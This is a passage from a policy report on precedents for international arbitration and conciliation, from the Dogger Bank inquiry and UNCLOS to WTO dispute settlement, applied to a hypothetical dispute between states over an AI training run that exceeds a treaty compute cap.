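Denmark and the Netherlands agreed in 1904 to arbitrate every dispute between them, without exceptions, but they had little reason to fear each other. President William Taft tried something similar between great powers in 1911, in treaties with Britain and France that covered any dispute that legal principles could decide. If the parties disagreed about whether a dispute qualified, a joint commission could decide. The US Senate removed that power and added exclusions of its own, and Taft abandoned the treaties.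 The senators mainly objected to letting an outside body decide what the United States had to arbitrate, and an AI treaty with compulsory jurisdiction would raise the same problem.

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

A crisis in 1904 showed that a government might accept an outside investigation even when its honour was plainly at stake. On the night of 21 October, Russian warships were crossing the North Sea on their way to fight Japan. Their crews mistook British fishing boats on the Dogger Bank for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire. They sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and hit one of their own cruisers. The British public was furious, and the Royal Navy prepared to intercept the fleet.

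The 1899 convention provided for commissions of inquiry, but it recommended them only for disputes involving neither honour nor vital interests, and this one involved both. France, an ally of Russia that had recently become friendly with Britain, helped persuade the two governments to use the procedure anyway. Russia left several officers at the Spanish port of Vigo to give evidence, and the rest of the fleet sailed on.

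Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard the witnesses in Paris. In February 1905, four months after the shooting, they reported that no torpedo boats had been present. Most found that the admiral in command was not justified in opening fire. They added that this did not discredit his military ability or his humanity, which made the report easier for Russia to accept. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

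The inquiry calmed the crisis mostly because, once both governments had agreed to wait for the facts, neither had to act at once and public anger had time to cool. It also helped that Russia was already losing a war to Japan and could hardly want another with Japan's ally. William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state, built on the idea in 1913 and 1914, when he signed about thirty treaties. The parties agreed to submit disputes to a commission and not to go to war while it investigated, usually for up to a year. Most of these treaties made no exception for disputes over national honour, probably because the commissions' reports were not binding.

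In the sample dispute, an inquiry of this kind could give A a reason to delay a strike while experts examined the site. But Russia's ships had finished firing by the time the admirals met, while B's chips might still be running during an inquiry. A's promise to wait would therefore favor B unless B also stopped the run.

### The British Guiana award

Britain was less willing to accept arbitration when its opponent was weak. It refused for decades to let arbitrators decide the whole of its border dispute with Venezuela over British Guiana, now Guyana. It agreed only after US President Grover Cleveland took up Venezuela's cause in 1895 and hinted at war. The tribunal created under an 1897 treaty had two British judges, two American judges and no Venezuelans, and its president was the Russian lawyer Friedrich Martens.

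On 3 October 1899 the tribunal unanimously gave Britain most of the disputed land, without giving reasons. A joint commission marked out the border, and Venezuela accepted the result in 1905, according to Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026). In 1962, shortly before Guyana became independent, Venezuela declared the award null and void. Its case drew heavily on a memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, one of its lawyers in 1899, published half a century later, after his death. Mallet-Prevost alleged that Martens had struck a deal with the British judges and pressed the Americans into a unanimous decision. This evidence was late, second-hand and from the losing side, but it was easier to believe because the tribunal hadn't explained its decision. Anyone who disliked the *Alabama* award, by contrast, could check that tribunal's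 argument ship by ship.

The dispute is now before the International Court of Justice. The Essequibo region, which Venezuela claims, makes up about two thirds of Guyana (OilNOW, *Venezuela’s refusal to abide by ICJ rulings “would be a breach*), and ExxonMobil found large amounts of oil offshore in 2015. A 1966 agreement between the parties let the UN Secretary-General choose how to settle the controversy, and in 2018 he chose the Court. The judges have twice confirmed their jurisdiction, and they held hearings on the validity of the award from 4 to 11 May 2026.

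The International Court of Justice had still not ruled by 21 November, as Silva (2026) reported in *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court*. The Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reported that a ruling was expected early in the new year. *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that Venezuela calls the 1899 award fraudulent and has already said it will not recognise any decision. Both sides observed the award for about sixty years, but it is now the subject of a second case, and Venezuela may reject that result too.

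### The *Alabama* standard and the sample dispute

The *Alabama* claims are the closest of these precedents to AI, because private companies train most of the largest models, just as private shipyards built the raiders. In the sample dispute, B's run takes place at a military site, and B would answer directly for its own armed forces. If a company in B had carried out the run instead, B might say that it did not know, or that it had no legal power to inspect a private data centre.

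The second excuse would fail under the 1872 award, because if B's law does not let officials inspect a data centre, B should have changed the law. Whether the first excuse succeeded would depend on what B had reasonable ground to believe. If the company had bought 20,000 advanced chips, or A had passed on a warning, B could hardly plead ignorance. The arbitrators also held that a neutral needed no warning about a ship whose purpose was obvious, and a tribunal might say the same of a very large unregistered cluster. A ruling by B's own regulator that the company had done nothing wrong would not protect B.

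B's best precedent is the *Shenandoah*, which left London as a merchant ship and was turned into a warship near Madeira by its new owners. All five arbitrators found that Britain was not to blame up to that point. A data centre built for ordinary cloud computing and then switched to a forbidden run would be a similar case, at least until B had some sign of the change. But Britain became responsible after the ship took on men in Melbourne, and B could become responsible if it let the company keep using the model after the facts were known.

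How much diligence B owed would depend on the risk. If a tribunal accepted the draft treaty's presumption that forbidden training is aimed at superintelligence, B would have to do almost everything possible, so its duty to take care would be nearly a duty to guarantee the result. A tribunal that thought the danger smaller would require less. The standard could therefore draw judges into the scientific argument about how dangerous AI is, unless the treaty specified the precautions, such as registering chips, licensing large runs and inspecting big clusters.

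Britain had weeks of warnings in 1862 and still failed to stop the *Alabama*. B would have much less time. With 20,000 chips, the company could pass the cap in about 35 hours, so an order that arrived two days late would be useless. B could show proper care only through controls already in place before the run began.

The remedy fits less well. Britain could pay for sunken ships because the ships had a price. If the company's model never escaped or hurt anyone, A's main losses would be a smaller lead over B and higher spending on defence. Those look very much like the indirect claims that the arbitrators rejected in June 1872.

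## How does the law of the sea compel arbitration, and what can states exclude?

The Hague Conferences could not make arbitration obligatory even for postal treaties. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which opened for signature in 1982, lets any of its roughly 170 parties start a binding case against another without fresh consent. But parties can exclude certain disputes. Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have excluded disputes over military activities, and the fifth, the United States, has never joined the convention.

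The convention governs how far a state's waters extend, who may sail, fish and drill in them, and how states must protect the sea. Its rules on disputes are in Part XV.

### From talks to a tribunal

Under Article 283, states in a dispute must first exchange views on how to settle it. Tribunals have applied this requirement leniently. A state may stop talking once it concludes that agreement is not possible, so the other side cannot delay a case for years by proposing more meetings.

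Another treaty between the same states can block compulsory arbitration, however. In 2000 arbitrators refused to hear a case that Australia and New Zealand had brought against Japan over southern bluefin tuna. The three countries also had a fisheries treaty that let them settle disputes by peaceful means of their own choice, and the arbitrators thought this ruled out compulsory arbitration under UNCLOS. Later arbitrators disagreed. The fisheries treaty's wording is very close to the dispute clauses in most of the AI texts, so a clause like this in one AI agreement might weaken a stronger clause in another.

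If talks fail, Article 286 lets either side take the dispute to a court or tribunal. Article 287 offers four, and each state may declare in advance which it prefers:

- the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg
- the International Court of Justice
- an Annex VII tribunal, made up of five arbitrators chosen for the case
- an Annex VIII tribunal, made up of specialists in fisheries, the marine environment, research or navigation

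If both states have chosen the same forum, the case goes there. ITLOS's *Declarations of States Parties* explains that if they have chosen different forums, or one of them has chosen none, the case goes to Annex VII arbitration unless they agree otherwise. A state therefore can't avoid a case by not choosing a forum. It also can't avoid one by refusing to name an arbitrator, because the president of ITLOS can fill the seat.

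### Automatic limits

Article 297 exempts some disputes from the binding procedures for all states. It mostly protects a coastal state's decisions about its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in which it controls fishing and drilling. The state need not accept a binding ruling on how many fish it lets foreign boats catch there, or on its refusal to admit a foreign research ship. Disputes about navigation, undersea cables and pollution in the zone can still go to a tribunal.

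Article 297 provides for compulsory conciliation instead in the worst fisheries disputes. Another state can demand it if, for example, the coastal state has plainly failed to stop overfishing from seriously endangering its stocks. The conciliators may not substitute their own judgement for the coastal state's.

### Optional exclusions

Article 298 lets a state exclude more disputes by filing a declaration, either when it joins or at any later time. The United Nations' *Declarations and statements* sets out the categories:

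- disputes over sea boundaries, and over historic bays or titles (waters that a state claims as its own because it has long treated them that way)
- disputes over military activities, and over the policing of the fishing and research rules that Article 297 protects
- disputes that the Security Council is handling under the UN Charter

Britain, Russia, France and China are among the states that have excluded military activities, according to *Other parties will respect U.S. declaration on "military activities"*. Their other choices differ somewhat:

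| State | Boundaries and historic title | Military activities | Law enforcement | Security Council matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Russia | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| France | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ukraine | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
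| India | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| United States | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party |

A state that excludes a kind of dispute also loses the right to sue other states over that kind of dispute. An exclusion cannot stop a case that has already begun, but a state that expects a case can file one beforehand. Australia excluded sea boundaries in March 2002, two months before its neighbour Timor-Leste became independent.

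The United States has not joined the convention, but a declaration drafted for its accession would give each state the exclusive right to decide which of its activities are military, without review, according to *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause*. The State Department also regards intelligence gathering at sea as a military activity. Other parties have not accepted that only the state concerned can decide, and tribunals have themselves ruled on whether activities are military. *The Scope of Compulsory Jurisdiction and Exceptions Thereto* (2021) notes that tribunal decisions on the limits of Part XV are in many respects hard to reconcile, so a state that files an exclusion cannot be sure how much it covers.

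### Why governments accepted the package

An earlier UN conference in 1958 produced four conventions on the sea with almost no binding procedures. States that wanted such procedures could sign a separate protocol, but few did.

The negotiations that led to UNCLOS ran from 1973 to 1982 and depended on a trade. Coastal states gained their 200-mile zones, while naval and shipping powers gained firm rights of passage through straits and other states' waters. Each group worried that the other would later stretch the text in its own favour. Compulsory settlement was meant to guard against this, and states had to accept it with the rest of the convention, because the convention allows only the reservations it expressly permits.

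The exclusions made compulsory arbitration acceptable to states. Naval powers would not let judges review their operations, and coastal states wanted similar protection for their fisheries patrols. Maritime boundaries were even harder to agree on. Some governments wanted to divide overlapping waters along a line halfway between the coasts, others wanted a looser test of fairness, and many did not trust judges to choose. Governments compromised on compulsory conciliation for boundary disputes.

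Governments also disagreed about the forum. Some favoured the International Court of Justice, while others distrusted it and wanted a new court or panels of specialists. Arbitration became the default because nearly all of them could accept it as a second choice.

An AI treaty might need a similar trade. States behind in AI would presumably want access to chips or to the benefits of advanced models, and leading states would want confidence that nobody was secretly catching up. If a treaty only imposed restrictions, a government would have less to lose by rejecting its dispute clause.

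### Ukraine v. Russia: what the tribunal could hear

Ukraine's case over its coastal rights, which began on 16 September 2016, shows how much of a claim can survive these limits. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Ukraine originally complained about oil and gas, fish, construction in the Kerch Strait, pollution and underwater heritage. Russia was building a bridge to Crimea across the strait, which joins the Black Sea to the Sea of Azov.

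In February 2020, the arbitrators ruled that they could not decide who owned Crimea. This removed the most valuable part of Ukraine's case, because rights to oil, gas and fish off a coast belong to whoever owns the coast. Ukraine filed a narrower version in May 2021, and Russia then obtained two changes to the timetable. One arbitrator died in 2023. The hearing ended in October 2024, and the award took another 18 months.

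Russia took part throughout the case and raised three broad objections to what remained of it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dispute Concerning Coastal State Rights in the Black Sea, Sea of Azov* (2026) summarises how the arbitrators dealt with them.

Russia argued that the Sea of Azov and the strait were historic waters, and both countries had excluded disputes over such waters under Article 298. The arbitrators held that they could examine whether this was true, and the evidence did not persuade them. A state that relies on an exclusion may have to prove the facts it depends on.

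Russia also argued that these were internal waters, which a state controls almost as fully as its land, and that UNCLOS did not regulate them. The arbitrators agreed that the waters were internal and found that the two countries had inherited this status from the Soviet Union. But they also found that some UNCLOS rules applied there anyway, so they went through Ukraine's claims one at a time.

Russia's last objection concerned events during the case. On 30 September 2022 it claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, including some on the Sea of Azov. It then argued that the dispute now also involved sovereignty over that coast and was therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The arbitrators replied that jurisdiction depends on the facts and law on the day a case begins, a rule that prevents a respondent from ending a case by seizing what is in dispute. When this case began in 2016, nobody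 disputed that Ukraine had a coast on the Sea of Azov, and nothing either party did six years later could undo the tribunal's jurisdiction.

### Ukraine v. Russia: the result

Russia's argument that the Sea of Azov was internal waters defeated most of Ukraine's navigation claims, though it did not stop the case. Ukraine had relied on the right of transit passage, which ships have in straits that connect two areas of open sea or exclusive economic zone. Because the Sea of Azov was internal, the Kerch Strait did not qualify.

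Ukraine might have done better under its 2003 treaty with Russia. The arbitrators noted that the treaty had given Ukrainian ships freedom of navigation in the strait, and that Russia needed Ukraine's agreement to impose traffic rules there. But Ukraine had told them that the treaty did not apply, and they would not decide a claim it had not made.

| Ukraine's complaint | Decision |
|---|---|
| Russia obstructed ships in the Kerch Strait and the Sea of Azov | Rejected |
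| Russia closed part of the Black Sea for about six months in 2021 | Rejected, since the closure met the conditions for a temporary suspension |
| Russia seized two drilling rigs | No jurisdiction |
| Russia put the rigs on its own shipping register | Rejected |
| Russia assessed the bridge, power cables and gas pipelines inadequately | Upheld |
| Russia failed to share those assessments | Upheld |
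| Russia failed to cooperate in protecting the sea around the strait | Upheld |
| Russia failed to assess a fibre-optic cable | Rejected for lack of proof |
| Russia mishandled an oil spill near Sevastopol | Rejected, since the spill was very small |
| Russia failed to protect shipwrecks and other heritage | Rejected for lack of proof |
| Russia made the dispute worse while the case was running | Rejected, since its conduct was not serious enough |

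Ukraine won on Article 206, under which a state must assess a project in advance if it has reasonable grounds to expect serious harm to the sea. The arbitrators thought Russia had assessed the projects too quickly for their size. Ukraine also claimed that Russia had collected too little data on the state of the strait before building, and Russia failed to rebut this. Russia never claimed to have shared the results of its assessments, and the arbitrators treated the duty to share them as absolute.

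These claims were easier to prove than most because Ukraine had to show only that Russia had not done the required work or sent out the reports, not that the bridge had damaged anything. The heritage claims required evidence of particular incidents in waters that Russia controlled, and Ukraine could not supply it.

All the decisions were unanimous, so the Russian arbitrator joined the findings against Russia. The remedies were slight and came almost eight years after the bridge opened. The arbitrators declared that Russia had broken the convention and considered that sufficient. They did not order Russia to stop any conduct, promise not to repeat it or pay compensation, and each side bore its own costs. They added that a state's ordinary duty to end a breach continued without an order.

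This is a modest result for nearly a decade of litigation. Part XV did bring a nuclear-armed state before a tribunal and keep the case going through a full-scale war. However, Russia lost only on points that did little harm to its interests, so the case is weak evidence of how a great power would react to a more damaging defeat.

### What remains after an exclusion

A state that excludes sea boundary disputes from arbitration must still accept compulsory conciliation. Each side names two conciliators, and those four choose a chair. If a government refuses to name anyone, the UN Secretary-General can appoint its conciliators, and the proceedings can go ahead even if that government stays away.

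The commission normally has 12 months to report. The two states must then negotiate on the basis of its report, and if the negotiations fail, the dispute can go to a tribunal only if both states consent. The procedure does not cover boundary disputes that arose before UNCLOS came into force in November 1994, or those that also require deciding which state owns land.

Article 298 does not provide for compulsory conciliation under its other exclusions. If a state excludes disputes about military activities, its opponent can propose conciliation but cannot start it alone. That gap would matter a great deal in an AI treaty that copied the article.

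### The Timor Sea settlement

Timor-Leste was the first country to use compulsory conciliation for a maritime boundary. It had a long-running dispute with Australia over the boundary and the Greater Sunrise gas field, but it could not sue because Australia had excluded boundary disputes from binding settlement in 2002. It began conciliation in April 2016.

Australia objected that the commission had no authority, partly because the two countries had agreed in a 2006 treaty to put off the boundary question for fifty years. The commission rejected the objection, and Australia stayed in the proceedings. In private meetings, the two governments first agreed on steps to build trust. Australia accepted Timor-Leste's decision to end the 2006 treaty, and Timor-Leste dropped two arbitrations it had brought against Australia.

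The commission could also discuss matters that judges drawing a boundary would normally leave aside. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, it treated arrangements for the Greater Sunrise gas field as part of any boundary agreement. Although the procedure's result was not binding, it led in just under two years to a binding treaty, which the two countries signed in March 2018. The treaty set a boundary and promised Timor-Leste 70% or 80% of the government revenue from the field, depending on where the gas would be processed.

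Both governments wanted a deal by then, as the Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh has stressed. Australia was also urging other countries to respect the law of the sea in Asia, so walking out of a procedure under the same convention would have been awkward.

### Cambodia and Thailand

The second boundary conciliation, between Cambodia and Thailand, began in worse conditions than the first. The two countries fought on their land border in 2025, and both claim an area of about 26,000 square kilometres in the Gulf of Thailand that may contain oil and gas. A 2001 memorandum was supposed to produce a boundary and joint development together, but the two sides held only five rounds of talks (Sato 2026, *Bridging the Gulf?*). Thailand cancelled the memorandum on 5 May 2026.

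Thailand excluded boundary disputes in 2011. Cambodia did the same when it joined UNCLOS in February 2026, but it withdrew that exclusion on 26 May and began conciliation a week later. Cambodia gave up little by withdrawing it, because Thailand's exclusion still prevented either country from taking the boundary to a tribunal without the other's consent. Cambodia could also now present itself as the side willing to go before a tribunal.

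Peter Taksøe-Jensen, one of Cambodia's conciliators, chaired the Timor Sea conciliation commission, as Kampuchea Thmey noted. Katrina Cooper, who chairs the new commission, helped represent Australia before the Timor Sea commission, according to the *Update on the Conciliation Proceedings* (2026) from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Her appointment on 14 August completed the new commission.

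Thailand has said the conciliation covers only the maritime boundary. Cambodia also wants a boundary treaty, but would accept joint development in the meantime, or failing that a report with recommendations, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Second Meeting of UNCLOS Conciliation Commission with Cambodia and Thailand* (2026). The Timor Sea commission's broad view of its task favours Cambodia on the question of scope.

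Progress so far has been procedural. At a meeting in The Hague in October, the parties agreed on measures to build trust, although the commission noted that they had not fully carried out earlier ones, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, Thailand Agree on Confidence-Building Measures at Second UNCLOS Conciliation Meeting* (2026). The latest meeting ended in Kuala Lumpur on 27 November. Xinhua's *Cambodia, Thailand agree to UN commission site visit in maritime boundary talks* (2026) reported that the parties set up a joint technical group with commission members and agreed that the commission should visit islands and other features off both coasts.

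Even this may be useful, because Thailand has suspended other bilateral talks while the conciliation lasts. In *After MOU 44* (2026), Chong De Xian of RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, argues that a neutral commission gives the two sides a channel for practical problems such as arrests of fishing boats. A government can also defend a proposal at home more easily if it came from the commission rather than the other side.

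### Exclusions in the sample dispute

Judging by Article 298, nuclear-armed states would want an AI treaty to exclude military activities from compulsory arbitration, and they would probably want that term to include intelligence work. India is a nuclear-armed state that has excluded nothing under UNCLOS, but it might still insist on a military exclusion for AI.

The military exclusion would weaken an AI treaty more than it weakens the law of the sea. Most disputes about fish, pollution or shipping involve civilians, and a government cannot easily turn a fishery into a naval operation, but it can put a cluster of chips on an army base. In the sample dispute, B trained its model at a military site, so a clause copied from Article 298 would probably end A's case. Under the American version, the exclusion would apply if B itself described the site as military.

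Permanent members of the Security Council would also like the exclusion for matters before the Council, because a single veto could then stop the Council from sending the dispute back to the tribunal. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that A appeal to the Council before taking Protective Actions, but that appeal might itself trigger the exclusion and deny A a hearing.

A's best chance would be to copy the part of Ukraine's case that succeeded. A could claim that B had failed to declare its chips or let the technical body monitor them, rather than ask the tribunal to judge B's military programme. B would reply that these duties also concerned a military activity, so the treaty would have to state that the exclusion did not cover them. A should also plead every limit that B might have broken, including the lower limit for further training of an old model, because Ukraine lost its navigation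 claims partly by basing them on one set of rules.

Conciliation would also be worth having if the drafters required it for disputes that fall under the military exclusion. B could not stop it from starting, but might tolerate it because the meetings would be private and the outcome would not be binding. A joint technical group could try to establish how many operations the chips had performed. The conciliation commission could also propose a trade that no judge could order, such as a visit to B's site in return for a visit to one of A's.

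The timetable is a serious weakness. Cambodia and Thailand took 178 days from the start of their conciliation to agree on a site visit, long enough for 20,000 chips to reach the cap about 120 times. Those two countries also share a reason to settle, because companies are unlikely to invest in drilling while the boundary is in dispute. But B might gain more from delay than from any agreement. Conciliators would need to start within days and, as with a commission of inquiry, B would have to stop the cluster while they worked. B may object that a duty to stop is the kind of binding outside control that it excluded.

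## How do WTO panels work, and what happened when appeals stopped?

Any WTO member can bring a trade case against another without getting its consent to that case. Members cannot opt out by filing a declaration, as states can under UNCLOS to keep disputes over military activities away from arbitrators. For almost 25 years, the losing state also could not stop a ruling from becoming binding. Since December 2019, it has been able to do so simply by appealing, because the Appellate Body lacks the members to hear the appeal.

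Governments have used the WTO's dispute system far more than any other. Members made 631 requests for consultations, the first step in a case, between 1995 and the end of 2024 (Ala'i, 2026, *WTO Dispute Settlement*). By comparison, the International Court of Justice opened 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025.

### A WTO case in order

The Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO member, runs the dispute process. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets a time limit for nearly every stage. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) calculates how long the stages took in cases from 1995 to mid-2020.

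| Stage | What happens | Official time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments talk in private | 60 days | 5.4 months |
| Panel | Usually three people rule on facts and law | 9 months at most | 17.1 months |
| Adoption | The report becomes binding unless all members object | Within 60 days | No figure |
| Appeal | Three Appellate Body members review the law | 60 to 90 days | 4.3 months |
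| Period for compliance | The loser changes its law or practice | 15 months as a guideline | 9.7 months if the parties agree on it, 11.5 if an arbitrator sets it |
| Compliance panel | A panel decides whether the change is enough | 90 days | 13.2 months |
| Retaliation | Arbitrators set the maximum amount | 60 days after the period for compliance ends | No figure |

The respondent has 10 days to answer a request for consultations and 30 days to begin them. If it misses either deadline, the complainant can ask for a panel immediately. Otherwise the complainant must wait 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases such as those involving perishable goods. Hoekman and colleagues found that governments settled almost two thirds of early disputes through consultations, and closer to half of later ones.

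The respondent can object to a panel once. At the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including the complainant, opposes it. The United States used its one objection on 24 November 2026, when Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

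The panel reads written arguments, holds hearings and sends both sides an interim report for comment. Other members with a substantial interest may also present arguments. A panel that finds a breach recommends that the state bring its measure (the law or practice at issue) into line with the agreement. If the state does not do so in time, the winner can retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

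The WTO once gave a target of about 15 months for a whole case with an appeal. Consultations, panel and appeal together took about 27 months, based on averages from Hoekman and colleagues. Adding a compliance period set by arbitration and a compliance panel brings the total to more than four years, not counting any arbitration over retaliation.

### Why the loser could not block a ruling

Before 1995, states brought trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). According to the WTO, a panel report became binding only by consensus, so any member could block it, including the one that had lost the case.

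The United States was often the frustrated winner. In the 1980s it increasingly turned to Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which let it impose penalties on its own authority. Other governments wanted it to stop. Hoekman and colleagues describe the WTO procedure as the resulting bargain, in which the United States got strict deadlines and an end to the loser's veto, and was supposed to bring its complaints to panels in return. (The duties in Brazil's new case come from Section 301 investigations.)

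The negotiators reversed the consensus rule, so a report now becomes binding unless every member agrees to reject it, and the winner is unlikely to agree. The same rule applies to creating a panel and authorizing retaliation. A small state can therefore pursue a case against a large one through to a penalty without needing any votes.

The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is closer to the old GATT, since the treaty's Executive Council needs consensus to find a violation. Under the WTO's rule, an accusation that inspectors had confirmed would stand unless the United States and China both voted to drop it.

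An older WTO brochure put compliance with rulings at about 90%. That figure probably somewhat overstates the system's power to change governments' behavior, because some governments do not mind losing. Hoekman and colleagues give the example of Mexico, which lost a case over its main telephone company's high charges. The ruling gave the government a reason to make the company change its prices, which the government may have wanted to do anyway.

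### What $13.64 million of olives shows about retaliation

A dispute over Spanish olives went through every stage except the appeal. In 2018 the United States put extra duties on ripe table olives from Spain, including anti-subsidy duties meant to cancel out the EU's subsidies to olive growers. Under Section 771B of the US Tariff Act, officials treated the growers' whole subsidy as if it had passed to the companies that process the olives.

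| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2019 | The EU requests consultations |
| 24 June 2019 | The Dispute Settlement Body creates a panel |
| 19 November 2021 | The panel rules against the anti-subsidy duties |
| 20 December 2021 | The report becomes binding |
| 14 January 2023 | The period for compliance ends |
| 20 February 2024 | A compliance panel finds that the United States has not done enough |
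| 29 October 2025 | Arbitrators set the limit on retaliation |
| 19 December 2025 | The EU gets permission to retaliate |

The first two dates come from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), and Fortune (2021) reported the ruling. The compliance panel's report, the WTO's *United States* (2024), covers the period in between. The United States could have stopped the case in 2021 by appealing, because the Appellate Body already had no members. Instead, it let the 2021 report become binding, then changed its reading of Section 771B without changing the section's text.

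Retaliation must equal the harm. Under Article 22.4 of the dispute rules, the trade benefits that the winner withdraws must be "equivalent" to those it has lost. Arbitrators usually estimate this by imagining that the loser had complied on time:

annual limit = exports expected with compliance − actual exports

The first figure is hypothetical, and the parties' estimates of it differed by tens of millions of dollars. USTR's *United States* (2025), the American summary of argument, includes their positions.

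| Calculation | Annual loss |
|---|---|
| EU: the United States removes the anti-subsidy duties completely, counting only Spain's losses | $33.5 million |
| The same, minus what other EU countries gained | $25.58 million |
| United States: its own model, with the duties removed | No more than $6.15 million |
| United States: a lawful study would have produced the same duties | Zero |
| Arbitrators' decision | $13.64 million |

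Much of the argument was about economic modelling. For example, Spanish olives also faced anti-dumping duties, which are meant to offset unfairly low prices and would have stayed in place. The United States calculated that including these duties in the model cut Spain's expected share of the American market from 35% to 26% and reduced the annual loss by about $4.6 million.

Kanth (2025) reported in *WTO* that the arbitrators rejected both sides' scenarios. For their calculation, they assumed that none of the growers' subsidy had passed to the processors. They also set a method for calculating retaliation if the United States used Section 771B against other EU farm products. When the EU received permission to retaliate, the United States objected that the award covered only Spain's losses and so allowed retaliation only on Spain's behalf, according to the WTO (2025).

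The remedy also doesn't cover past losses. Nobody will compensate Spanish exporters for the sales they lost between 2018 and the end of 2025. At the arbitrators' rate, the losses after the compliance deadline came to about $40 million. Ecuador did worse in its long dispute over the EU's banana tariffs. Hoekman and colleagues note that it received no compensation for more than twenty years of lost trade.

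A state can also keep the law that breaches its obligations and accept retaliatory tariffs, although it still has a formal duty to comply. Spamann's *The Myth of ‘Rebalancing’ Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* rejects the common view among lawyers that equal retaliation restores the balance between the two states. The right to retaliate did little for Antigua, which was allowed to suspend American intellectual property rights after a case about internet gambling but never found a way to do so, according to Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

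### How one state emptied the Appellate Body

The WTO's negotiators removed the losing party's power to block a ruling, but any WTO member can block the appointment of an appeals judge because the Dispute Settlement Body appoints judges by ordinary consensus. The Appellate Body should have seven judges, who serve four-year terms and may serve twice.

The first Trump administration objected to every appointment to the Appellate Body as sitting members' terms ran out. An appeal needs three members, but by 11 December 2019 only one was left, and that member's term ended in November 2020. *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?* (Van den Bossche, 2023) reports that the body left ten of its last 13 appeals unfinished.

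Article 16.4 of the WTO's dispute rules bars the Dispute Settlement Body from adopting a panel report until any appeal is over. Because nobody is left to hear appeals, a losing state can stop a report from becoming binding by appealing. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void.

### The American complaints and the replies

The United States began objecting to the Appellate Body well before Donald Trump's presidency, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Its main objection is that the body's members made new law. In the American view, they limited what governments could do against dumped and subsidised imports, giving other countries through rulings what they had failed to get in negotiations. At a meeting in October 2026, the United States identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

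It also complained about procedure. In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision for all members that addressed these points, and Van den Bossche lists its terms:

| American complaint | Answer in the 2019 draft |
|---|---|
| Rulings add to or reduce members' rights and obligations | They may not |
| Appeals run past 90 days | The limit holds unless the parties agree to extend it |
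| Members finish cases after their terms end | They need the Dispute Settlement Body's permission, and the hearing must have taken place before the term ended |
| Rulings cover questions that the dispute does not raise | Members may decide only what they need to resolve the dispute |
| Members re-examine what a country's own law means | That is a question of fact, so an appeal cannot cover it |
| Members treat earlier rulings as binding | Rulings create no precedent, though consistency has value |

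The United States took little part in the talks behind the draft and proposed no wording. Van den Bossche, who was a member of the Appellate Body until 2019 and at one time its chair, makes this reluctance seem harder to understand than it is. The existing rules already contained several of the draft's limits, including the 90-day deadline and the ban on adding obligations, so a promise to respect them might not have reassured a government that thought the Appellate Body had been ignoring them.

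The complaint about deadlines is the weakest. Appeals ran late, but Hoekman and colleagues point out that panels exceeded their time limits by much more, and the United States did not stress that.

The complaint about anti-dumping law is stronger. Under Article 17.6 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, if a rule has more than one permissible meaning, a panel must accept a government's action that rests on any of them. The Appellate Body kept finding that the rules before it had only one permissible meaning, so this lenient standard of review made no difference. Howse, who is otherwise unimpressed by the American case, thinks the Appellate Body ignored the provision.

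A deeper problem was that WTO members had no practical way to correct the Appellate Body. A government that dislikes how a court reads a statute can ask its parliament to amend it, but WTO members need broad agreement to change their rules and rarely reach it. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, one of the first Appellate Body members, warned in 2002 about the imbalance between the WTO's successful court and its weak legislature.

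The other members reply that the rules require them to fill vacancies as they arise, even during talks about reform. On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the selection of new judges begin. The United States refused again, saying it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body while members were still discussing reform.

### Appeals into the void

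WTO members issued 12 new requests for consultations in 2025, half of them against the United States. Whether such a case ends in a binding ruling now depends largely on the losing party, which can block the panel's report by appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer functions. Ala'i counted 31 of these "appeals into the void" by January 2026.

The best-known came a month later. The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law, offered clean energy projects a larger tax credit if they used enough American-made parts. China challenged these bonuses, and on 30 January 2026 a panel ruled that they broke WTO agreements on goods, investment measures and subsidies, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026). The United States appealed, and at the 24 February meeting where members discussed the appeal, it also blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, according to *WTO* (Kanth,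 2026).

The American delegate argued that the panel had missed a chance to deal with China's own industrial policies. That may be a fair criticism of WTO law, which the United States considers too weak on Chinese subsidies. But this appeal will never test the panel's reasoning, as an appeal is supposed to do.

Governments other than the United States have also done this. The EU and Indonesia both appealed in November 2025 after a panel ruled on European steel duties, although the EU has repeatedly called for the Appellate Body's return. The EU said it had asked Indonesia to use arbitrators instead.

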